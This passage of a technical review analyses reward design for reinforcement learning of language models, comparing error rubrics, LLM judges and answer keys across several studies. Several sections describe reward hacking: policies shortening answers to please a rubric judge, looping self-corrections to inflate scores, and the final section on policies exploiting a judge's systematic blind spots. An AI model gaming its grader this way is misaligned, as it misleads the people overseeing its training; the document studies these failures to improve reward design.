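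Training with the rubric clearly improved the policy, probably more than training with the plain judge did. But the data are compatible with the rubric giving anywhere from about half the benefit of an answer key to slightly more than the key.

All the policies were tested on the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison might narrow these intervals. But the intervals don't include variation between training runs. Weir and colleagues show one run for each reward, and repeating a run with a different random seed could change its score by more than 0.9 points.

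The scores are also somewhat too high because Weir and colleagues tested each policy on all 340 problems after every ten training steps and reported its best result. If a policy's true accuracy were 15%, the best of ten independent tests would average about 18%. The inflation is probably smaller here because the tests reused the same problems. It affects every trained policy, but it is largest for those whose accuracy varies most from test to test.

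Choosing the best checkpoint also requires an answer key. In a field without one, a developer would see only the judge's scores, which can be misleading. The policy learned to satisfy the plain judge fastest, but then seemed to overfit to it and did poorly on the test problems. A fair test of training without an answer key would fix the stopping point in advance or choose it from the judge's scores.

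### Shorter responses and the length penalty

The policy learned to earn rewards from the judges much more easily than from the answer key, even though Weir and colleagues had used the answer key to choose the training settings. They think response length may be part of the reason. Responses became much shorter around the time the training reward peaked.

An error rubric can encourage shorter responses, because a response with fewer steps has fewer places for an error to appear. It also matches fewer keywords, so the judge checks it against fewer items and has fewer chances to flag an error falsely. A bare answer contains no reasoning errors. An answer key gives short responses no such advantage, because a short wrong answer still gets 0.

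To discourage very short responses, Weir and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the rubric reward:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{200-\xi}{200}\right)$$

The paper doesn't define $\xi$, but it is presumably the response length in tokens. The paper also describes the term as added to the reward, though it has to be subtracted to work as a penalty. A response of 20 tokens then loses 0.9, one of 100 tokens loses 0.5, and one of 200 or more loses nothing. The penalty could therefore matter only if the policy was producing responses shorter than 200 tokens, roughly a paragraph, when it was allowed more than 5,000.

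The penalty may have mattered a lot. Weir and colleagues report that it raised the best accuracy by 4.7 points, to 3.8 points above training with the answer key, and made accuracy steadier during training. Both figures imply an accuracy of 19.9%, which confirms that the 15.2% in the main results is for the rubric without the penalty.

The rubric reward with the length penalty scored 3.8 points higher than the answer key, but this doesn't show that a rubric can beat an answer key. Weir and colleagues report no run that combined the answer key with the penalty, which might have helped there too if responses also became too short. The lead has a standard error of 2.9 points, so it could also be chance. The 4.7-point gain from the penalty is uncertain for the same reason.

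### A policy that started unusually low

An accuracy of 5.5% is surprisingly low for this model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.9% for Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME, whose problems are probably harder than most in NuminaMath, but with much longer responses allowed. Weir and colleagues had just fine-tuned the model on written solutions, after which its traces were short, and they set a tight length limit.

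DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest that the length limit lowered scores. In the earlier detection test, 75% of its NuminaMath traces reached the right answer, but it scored only 15.5% when Weir and colleagues cut its responses off at about 5,000 tokens to compare it with the trained policies. They also changed the grader from Claude to Math-Verify, which may account for some of the drop, but many of the responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

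Some of the policy's improvement may therefore have come from recovering skills it already had, or from learning to state a final answer in a form that Math-Verify recognises. Even a fairly inaccurate judge could teach that, which would help explain why training with a cheap judge worked nearly as well as training with an answer key, although the detection tests had suggested that a rubric preserves only a small part of the training signal. Weir and colleagues don't report how accurately Nova Lite judged this policy's traces, and they didn't train a comparison policy with random rewards, which have produced large gains in some Qwen models.

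### How many gold labels the rubric saved

Weir and colleagues say that their method needs as few as 20% of the gold labels that verifiable rewards require. This is correct for the reinforcement learning stage, because at 5.5% accuracy, collecting 200 failures takes about 210 labelled problems, or 15% of the 1,400 that the answer-key run used.

Both policies were first trained on 1,600 worked solutions. Including these, the rubric run used about 1,810 labelled problems, or about 60% of the 3,000 used in the answer-key run. Both runs also used the 340 test problems to choose a checkpoint. Worked solutions can cost more to produce than final answers, and the rubric pipeline uses them again to diagnose failures.

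In mathematics, the rubric was also based on failures from a sample of the problems used for reinforcement learning. For up to one training problem in seven, the judge may have had a rubric item that Claude wrote after seeing that problem's solution. A developer who applied the rubric to thousands of unlabelled problems would lose most of this help.

### Coding

The coding experiment has no answer-key run to compare with. On 80 test problems from SWE-Bench, the policies produced these results:

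| Model | Bugs fixed | Patches completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 0 |
| Plain judge | 0 | 2 (2.5%) |
| Rubric | 2 (2.5%) | 16 (20%) |
| Mistral 7B, for comparison | 0 | 12 (15%) |

Two fixed bugs are too few to support a conclusion. If each fix were equally likely to come from the rubric policy or the plain-judge policy, both would come from the rubric policy about a quarter of the time.

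The increase in completed patches is much too large to be sampling error, but a completed patch only has to contain some code and run without an execution error. At least 14 of the 16 completed patches didn't fix the bug, and Mistral 7B completed 12 patches without fixing any bugs. The policy seems to have learned from the rubric to submit code that runs. That may be because it had completed no patches before reinforcement learning, so its failures would have included many empty or broken patches for the rubric to describe.

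### Criteria from reference answers and documents

Both experiments used tasks with answers that a program can check. For tasks without such answers, the best-known results come from Gunjal and colleagues, who trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. They based their rubric criteria on reference answers rather than observed errors.

Their best method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than training with one overall rating from a judge. It also scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have learned some of that model's preferences. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since it found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained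 model, while judges without one preferred the original.

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. This comes closest to measuring what a trusted answer is worth in an open-ended field:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with reference answer | 31.7% |
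| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without reference answers did about as well as an overall rating made with them. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric significantly beat that rating, but the difference is 0.3 points. Giving the rubric's writer a reference answer added another 3.9 points. Rubrics helped judges of every size, and the smallest judge gained the most.

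The results for "pitfall" criteria are the most relevant to error rubrics. Pitfalls make up about 13% of the medical rubric items, and removing them left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to guess which mistakes the policy will make. If so, collecting real failures should work better, but they didn't test that.

Criteria can also be drawn from documents instead of a study of errors. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues based theirs on roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. After training, their eight-billion-parameter Llama model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics and improved on four benchmarks with answer keys, including GPQA-Diamond. This is useful evidence from outside the Qwen family, though it doesn't show how much an answer key would have added.

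### Penalising flaws seen during training

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an error rubric on a task with no answer key. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, scoring the scripts for each request on several criteria. As the policy improved, every script in a group sometimes got full marks on a criterion, so that criterion no longer affected GRPO's advantages. They had GPT-5.4 compare the current scripts and replace such criteria with new ones.

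They tested two kinds of replacement. One gave credit for a desirable quality, and the other gave full credit if a flaw seen in the current scripts was absent, and less credit the worse the flaw was. Everything else about the procedure stayed the same. Averaged over four training runs and three types of video, the scores out of 100 were:

| Rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.7 |
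| Fixed criteria | 72.0 |
| Replacements reward desired qualities | 74.0 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements penalise observed flaws | 75.8 |

Penalising flaws nearly doubled the gain over fixed criteria, from 2.0 points to 3.8. Tian and colleagues argue that a criterion about a flaw leaves the writer free to fix it in different ways, which matters when a request has many good answers. Pitfall criteria were ineffective in the other study. This contrast suggests that negative criteria work better when they describe mistakes the policy is making, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

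The method still differs from an error rubric because it adds up points instead of failing a script for a single flaw, keeps many of its original criteria, and has no gold labels to show which flaws matter. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the final scripts, though the grading criteria were fixed and people also favoured the method in blind comparisons.

### Expert criteria for search queries

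Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard want to train agents for finance, but their experiment in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset with known answers. The policy rewrites a question as a search query, and part of its reward depends on whether the search finds passages containing the right answer.

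The rest of the reward comes from a judge with four criteria, such as preserving the meaning of the question and keeping important names. Bansal and colleagues took these from experts' explanations of about 100 graded rewrites, both good and bad. But they say they used the general themes "rather than the individual failure modes", so the criteria aren't an error taxonomy either.

The metric was how often a passage with the answer appeared in the top three search results. The best policy with expert criteria reached 74.0%, compared with 68.0% for one trained on a hit-or-miss reward. But searching with the original question reached 71.9%, so the useful gain is about two points. A policy trained on a graded search reward without the expert criteria also reached 71.9%, which suggests that the criteria produced the gain.

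Another problem with the comparison to the hit-or-miss reward is that Bansal and colleagues resampled groups with identical rewards only when they used graded rewards. The study supports adding expert criteria to an answer-based reward, but it provides little evidence about training in finance when there are no answers to check against.

### A reasoning judge with no list

Aggarwal and colleagues use a judge that reasons about each response before scoring it. They argue that such a judge applies criteria implicitly and doesn't need a written rubric. They trained a Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare, then averaged its accuracy over five competitions:

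| Reward | Uses reference answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | No | 36.1% |
| 1.7-billion-parameter judge | No | 38.8% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge | No | 41.9% |
| The same judge, trained on the policy's answers | No | 43.4% |
| Math-Verify | Yes | 35.7% |
| Trained judge with reference answers | Yes | 43.2% |

The trained judge worked equally well as a reward with and without reference answers, although having them made its verdicts about ten points more accurate. Math-Verify did badly because it often fails to recognise equivalent forms of a complicated answer. The comparison is fairer on 3,000 problems with answers that are easy to check, where Math-Verify reached 39.6% and the judge without reference answers reached 41.2%. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so this difference may be due to chance, but there is no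 sign that the judge did worse.

This is stronger evidence than the rubric experiment provided that a judge can replace an answer key on mathematics, but the conditions were favourable. The judge was about nineteen times the size of the policy. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained it on 18,774 examples of the policy's answers, each labelled correct or incorrect by another model, so they still used correctness labels, but to train the judge rather than the policy.

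Training the judge on the policy's own answers seems to have mattered. Judges trained on answers from other models produced policies with 40.4% and 41.1% accuracy, slightly below the 41.9% from the untrained judge. This fits Weir and colleagues' decision to build their rubric from the policy's own failures. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter judge didn't help either, and accuracy fell from 38.8% to 37.8%. An error list might help such a weak judge more than a strong one, but Aggarwal and colleagues didn't give either judge a list.

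They also trained on ordinary chat requests, which have no correct answers, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model to compare pairs of responses from the policy. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares responses with those of a reference model, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. Training with a conventional reward model gave 43.0%, so the reasoning judge added little on this test. The reasoning judge did better on the difficult prompts in another test, with 8.5% against 6.0%.

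### Checking the judge's objections

Mathematical proofs are a good test for judges because experts can grade them even without an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs using a judge that lists the problems it finds and scores each proof against a general standard. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a mostly sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0.

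The judge learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. These proofs contained many real mistakes, but the judge never received a list of them, and these criteria didn't come from a collection of errors.

Rewarding a judge only for accurate scores doesn't teach it to find the right mistakes. It can correctly give a bad proof 0 while objecting to a valid step, and still receive full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore used mathematicians' ratings of the judge's reports to train a second model, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the judge's score accuracy by the quality of its report to calculate its reward, so a correct score with invented objections received little.

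With this extra check, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The checking model also measured this improvement, so some of it may reflect the judge learning what that model accepts. Still, the check addresses a weakness in the method of Weir and colleagues, which does not establish that the error a judge reports is really in the trace. Their second check only repeated the same prompt, while Shao and colleagues trained their checker for the task.

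The policy also receives a reward for assessing its own proofs. The proof's score counts for 76% of the total reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A policy that writes a fatally flawed proof and accurately describes the flaw can receive 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives nothing. The best strategy is to find the flaw and fix it before submitting the proof.

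As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues ran the judge many times on each new proof and had the checking model review every objection. If the checking model upheld enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof got that score, and if it upheld no objections, the proof got 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely.

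Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computing power, since for each problem it started with 64 proofs, had each one judged 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

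The expert grades make this the strongest evidence here that a judge can support training where answers can't be checked by simple matching. But Shao and colleagues report no policy trained without the checking model, so the grades don't show how much it contributed to the policy. The paper also doesn't compare its general standard with a list of specific errors.

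## Adding error rubrics to answer checking

A judge that only compares final answers with an answer key gives full reward to a right answer reached by flawed reasoning, such as a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel out. A rubric can therefore be useful even when an answer key exists, because the judge can use it to check the steps.

Gupta and Joshi note that a right answer from flawed steps counts as a missed error only if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. Valid reasoning matters to anyone who wants to rely on the steps as well as the answer, or to use the policy on new problems where the same flawed steps may give a wrong answer.

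### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Estimates of how often flawed reasoning leads to a right answer vary widely. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude check 2,000 mathematics answers from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the right ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no such cases on MATH-500. They argue that mathematics problems have so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one. They found many more cases when they asked models which of two responses people preferred, a task where guessing is right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation for 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%.

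Models also appear to take more shortcuts on harder problems. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, had a panel of models look for solutions that replaced the key step with guessing, searching or recall. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. On the harder problems, the share of right answers it flagged ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model.

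Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But with those error rates, the panel would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were really shortcuts. Their definition of a shortcut also includes some valid reasoning. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, but the matching product proves the answer, since a whole number has only one prime factorisation.

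Rewarding only final answers still favours sound reasoning on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified version of GRPO. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. If $\alpha > \beta$, sound traces have a positive average advantage and flawed ones a negative one. The difference $\alpha - \beta$ plays the same role as $s - m$ did for a judge, so an answer key is in effect an imperfect but usually good judge of reasoning.

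However, when the policy can produce a problem's answer without working it out, $\beta$ is nearly as large as $\alpha$, and checking answers against the key does almost nothing to encourage proper reasoning.

### Six ways to be right by accident

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, built a taxonomy of these cases. They started with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on an answer key, and collected four responses to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the responses with reference solutions and drafted a list of ways in which flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators then checked each response, using an "other" label for anything the draft didn't cover, and the researchers revised the list. It has six categories:

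| Category | Illustration | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that it isn't zero, and the solution happens to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a rule for 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
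| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors are much more serious than others. A teacher might take off a point for a neglected precondition but would give little credit for a miracle step.

Flawed reasoning can reach the right answer through a coincidence that is hard to spot. In one problem, the policy had to undo six rounds of a process, each made up of three operations on a point. It mistook each operation for a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still right because two rounds of this process bring any point back to where it started, and so do six.

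The error rubrics of Weir and colleagues would miss most of this, because their items come only from traces with wrong answers.

Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 problems for which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on flawed reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The problems were chosen because they invite these errors, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

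### Answers without a derivation

To investigate where the right answer comes from in solutions with miracle steps, Mang and colleagues had the small model give a final answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other kinds of flaw.

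They think the model had memorised some of the answers during its original training, but they describe the link as a correlation. With sixty-four guesses, a model might also find the right answer by chance or by narrowing it down from features of the question. Stronger evidence of memorisation comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which found that Qwen2.5 models often answer MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only part of the question.

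A model can also answer without a derivation when it hasn't memorized the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. They measured how much the answer depended on the written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at each point and checking whether the answer changed. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On the tasks where it ended up very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Some of the written reasoning evidently didn't contribute to the answer, so a judge could find no errors in it, but that wouldn't show how the model got its answer.

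### A separate rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues turned their taxonomy into a reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems, following instructions based on the six categories. For example, the rubrics give points for explicitly checking constraints, to counter neglected preconditions, and for showing how each step follows from the last, to counter miracle steps. Each rubric has sections on the choice of strategy, the calculations, and the argument leading to the conclusion. The instructions forbid criteria tied to one method, so that any valid solution can earn full marks.

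The rubrics come from a taxonomy of errors, but they are mostly presence-based. For example, a solution earns points for checking that *x* isn't zero before dividing by it, whereas an error rubric would fail a solution that divides without checking.

Scoring every attempt with Gemini would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller judge, the Rubric Reward Model. Gemini scored a collection of sample solutions, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to predict its scores. The model reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis and returns a whole number $s$ from 0 to 10. The policy's reward is

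$$r = \frac{s}{10}$$

This completely replaces the answer-key reward. The key was used only to remove problems that Gemini had answered wrongly, about a tenth of the original 10,000.

In a test of how well judges detect flawed reasoning behind correct answers, the Rubric Reward Model reached an F1 of 0.69, while a Qwen model given the six categories as a general checklist reached 0.55. The gap may not mean that rubrics for single problems work better than general error lists, because only the Rubric Reward Model had been trained on Gemini's scores. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the value of the rubrics from the value of a strong teacher. Even among solutions given a perfect score, 17.6% had flawed reasoning.

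### Who verified the improvement

The main result uses a measure called Verified Pass@1024, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a policy's 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a policy trained on the answer key scored 26.7%, and one trained with the rubrics scored 62.6%. Without the check on reasoning, the scores were about 58% and 84%.

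So Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the judge, and verified the results. Human annotators checked Gemini's verdicts on 859 solutions and agreed with 88% of them. It was about equally strict with both policies. It accepted 3% of the solutions that people considered flawed and rejected 17% of those they considered sound. (Mang and colleagues write that it makes very few spurious accusations, but 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged were sound according to the annotators.)

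A 3% rate of wrongly accepted solutions is low for a single answer, but the errors add up over 1,024 attempts. If 50 of the attempts at a problem reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, the chance that Gemini accepts at least one is 78%. This could inflate either policy's score, and it probably favors the policy that produces more right answers. The measure is also a poor guide to the quality of a typical single attempt.

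The improvement looks smaller in the human labels. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 38% of the right answers from the policy trained on the key (152 of 403) and 33% of those from the policy trained with rubrics (153 of 457). That difference could be due to chance.

The kinds of flaw did seem to change. By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the policy wrote longer solutions with more places to make a mistake. But Mang and colleagues exclude flawed solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because the rubric couldn't have corrected them. A policy that had learned to satisfy the rubric without reasoning properly would produce such solutions, so the true fall in miracle steps may be smaller.

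### Combining two rewards

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer key, but a developer who has one would probably rather keep it and add a check on the steps. Ye and colleagues tried simply adding the answer-key score to the score from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, but the results were worse than with the key alone. Their seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 49.9% accuracy on five benchmarks with the key and 47.3% with the combined score. The policy had learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score.

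They did better by using the step scores only to choose training examples. For each problem, they generated extra attempts, kept the right answers with the best-scored steps, and balanced them with wrong answers. The rewards still came from the answer key. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, and 6% of right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO. Because the policy got no direct reward for a high step score, training put less pressure on it to raise that score.

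Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, put the rubric back into the reward but apply its judgements to individual steps. To show why, they had a model check every step in 1,000 solutions by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of the steps in those solutions were wrong. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce those wrong steps. It would also penalise the right steps in solutions with wrong answers, which made up 49.9% of the steps in that group.

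The second percentage overstates the problem. The checking model had to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that followed logically from a mistake counted as right. Penalizing such a step isn't obviously unfair. In addition, a sound opening step will appear in both successful and failed attempts, so some of the misplaced reward and penalty averages out.

### Rubrics from contrasting attempts

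Xie and colleagues made rubrics for about 16,500 mathematics problems. GPT-5 attempted each problem several times, and the researchers used the answer key to separate the right attempts from the wrong ones. GPT-5 then compared the two groups and wrote a rubric, usually with seven or eight items. On average, a rubric has 4.6 recommended steps, 1.3 pitfalls and 0.7 bonuses for especially clever reasoning, plus an item for the final answer.

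Comparing the two groups has an advantage over studying only failures, as Weir and colleagues' method does. A habit that appears in both right and wrong attempts probably didn't cause the failures. But the failures come from GPT-5 rather than the policy. If GPT-5 solved a problem every time, it had no failures to study and could only guess at the pitfalls.

Another model judged 98% of all items and 96% of the pitfalls valid. This shows that the pitfalls describe real mistakes, though the policy may never make them.

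### Following one step's reward

During training, the policy has to write its solution in numbered steps. A judge decides which rubric items apply and assigns each to a step. Item $j$ then contributes

$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} +0.8/N_S & \text{if it is a recommended step that the solution contains} \\ -1.0/N_P & \text{if it is a pitfall that the solution falls into} \\ +1.0/N_B & \text{if it is a bonus that the solution earns} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

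where $N_S$, $N_P$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of items of each type. The contributions to step $k$ of attempt $i$ add up to $d_{k,i}$, which is compared with the same step in the other attempts:

$$\bar{d}_{k,i} = \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for step $k$. If every attempt scores the same on a step, $\bar{d}_{k,i}$ is zero. The advantage for all the words in the step is

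$$A_{k,i} = \frac{b_i - \mu_b}{\sigma_b} + \bar{d}_{k,i}$$

where $b_i$ is 0.9 for a right answer plus 0.1 for following the format, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of $b$ in the group. The first term is ordinary GRPO. The second raises or lowers it for each step.

In one training problem, the task is to find $xy + 1/(xy)$ given $x + 1/y = 3$ and $y + 1/x = 4$. Multiplying the equations gives $xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12$, so the answer is 10. The rubric has three recommended steps, worth 0.27 each, and one pitfall, expanding the product incorrectly, especially by losing the 2.

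Suppose the policy makes four attempts, and all of them multiply the equations correctly in step 1. In step 2, two attempts expand the product correctly and two drop the 2. Of the two that drop it, one gives 12 as its answer and the other gives 10 anyway, which is a miracle step.

| Attempt | $d$ for step 2 | Step term | Answer term | Advantage, step 2 | Advantage, step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
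| 2 with correct expansion, answer 10 | +0.27 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 | +0.58 |
| 1 that loses the 2, answer 12 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 | −1.73 |
| 1 that loses the 2, answer 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 | +0.58 |

In the last row, training discourages the faulty expansion, which would have had an advantage of +0.58 with an answer key alone.

The last column shows that the attempt that answered 12 is still penalised for its correct first step. Every attempt got step 1 right, so the step term for that step is zero. The method therefore fixes only part of the problem that Xie and colleagues diagnosed.

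They also claim that no attempt can raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. This claim is too strong, because the overall advantage includes the step term. In the groups of eight used for training, the only step that satisfies the judge can gain up to 2.65, as much as the only right answer can. However, keeping the terms separate does stop errors in the rubric scores from distorting the comparison of final answers.

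### What the step rewards improved

Xie and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. They compared it with training on the answer key alone, and with the method of Gunjal and colleagues, which merges the rubric verdicts into one score for the whole response. They also repeated the comparison with only one type of rubric item at a time:

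| Rubric items used | One score per response | Scores for each step |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer key only) | 67.3% | – |
| Recommended steps | 68.5% | 71.4% |
| Pitfalls | 67.7% | 72.0% |
| Bonuses | 68.0% | 70.9% |
| All | 69.0% | 72.5% |

The pitfall row is the closest to an error rubric. The pitfalls added almost nothing to the answer key when they were part of a single score, but nearly five points when they were attached to steps. Differences of about a point between item types mean little, since replacing the judge with another model changed the average by up to 1.7 points.

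Comparing each step with its counterparts was essential. Without it, accuracy fell to 56.8%, because the policy put its whole solution into step 1 and received all the credit there. Keeping the answer and step terms separate mattered much less. A version that merged them before assigning the result to steps reached 72.1%.

With a 32-billion-parameter policy, the full method averaged 75.8%, compared with 72.3% for the answer key alone. On four programming benchmarks, where unit tests checked the answers, the full method scored 1.9 points higher than the tests alone on one, about the same on two and 0.7 points lower on the fourth.

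The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the policy trained with step rewards answered 14 correctly, and a model that checked the steps found no errors in those solutions. The policy trained with one score per response answered 12 correctly, and the checking model found a wrong step in two of those solutions.

### Self-correction loops

Xie and colleagues also looked for solutions that keep restarting or correcting themselves without getting anywhere. They counted a solution as looping if it had more than twenty self-correction phrases, repeated a step heading, or consisted of more than a tenth duplicate paragraphs. They applied this to 960 attempts at the 2025 AIME problems:

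| Training | Attempts that loop | Self-correction phrases per attempt | Accuracy when looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% |
| One rubric score per response | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% |
| Step rewards | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% |

They attribute the loops to reward hacking. When the rubric score covers the whole response, a policy can try to raise the score by visibly and repeatedly checking its work. With step rewards, the policy can finish a step and move on.

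But the untrained model looped more often than either trained one, so training with a single score changed the kind of looping without increasing it overall. The untrained model hardly ever corrected itself and must have looped mainly by repeating headings or paragraphs, while the model trained with a single score corrected itself about 25 times per attempt. The comparison also leaves out a policy trained on the answer key alone, which may have learned to do the same. Step rewards clearly reduced the loops, but the rubric score may not have caused them.

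### What works without an answer key

Writing a rubric for each problem is the easiest approach to extend to problems without an answer key. In Mang and colleagues' method, Gemini wrote the rubrics from the problems alone, and the policy's reward never depended on the key. They did use the key to remove the tenth of problems that Gemini answered wrongly. Without it, they would have had to keep those problems and the rubrics Gemini wrote for them. In a field that Gemini knows less well, that share would be larger, and nobody would know which rubrics to distrust.

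Judging individual steps doesn't require an answer key either, but the steps must be comparable. Xie and colleagues compare steps that have the same number, although the second step of one solution may do something quite different from the second step of another. *FaithMed* (2026) applies step-level rubric rewards to medical reasoning, where a model searches for evidence before it answers. It compares steps taken in similar situations with similar evidence, which seems better suited to work that doesn't follow a standard order.

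Comparing right and wrong attempts requires a way to tell them apart, which here is an answer key. Without a key, experts could sort enough attempts for one error rubric covering a whole field, but probably not several attempts at each of 16,500 problems.

Human explanations can serve some of the purpose of an answer key. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare responses and gave extra reward when a model's main criticisms matched those a person had written. In a small test with 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified sound criticisms 92% of the time when it could compare them with the human ones, and 73% of the time when it couldn't. The reward still required the model to pick the response that people preferred, so the explanations supplemented a known answer.

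The answer term is the hardest part of Xie and colleagues' formula to replace, and their pitfalls can't substitute for it. When they checked 100 attempts from training, the judge matched 24.2% of the pitfalls in attempts with wrong answers and 2.5% in attempts with right ones. With about 1.3 pitfalls per problem, a rule that failed any attempt with a match would catch at most about 30% of the wrong answers. A developer could use a judge's overall verdict as the answer term, but then the same judge might supply both terms, and a policy that learned to mislead it would gain reward from both.

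## How models exploit the judge's mistakes

A judge that does well on a test set can still ruin a training run, because training changes the traces it has to judge. A mistake on a fixed set of traces only lowers the judge's measured accuracy, but according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), any systematic mistake during training becomes an incentive for the policy.

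Suppose a policy writes 100 traces. Thirty are sound, 69 contain ordinary errors, and one contains an unusual error that the judge never detects. The judge passes 90% of the sound traces and 10% of those with ordinary errors, so its balanced accuracy is about 89%. The unusual trace barely affects that figure. But traces like it always get a reward of 1, while sound traces get 0.9 on average, so GRPO favours the unusual error even over sound reasoning. If that error eventually replaced all the others, the judge's balanced accuracy would fall to 45%, although the judge hadn't changed.

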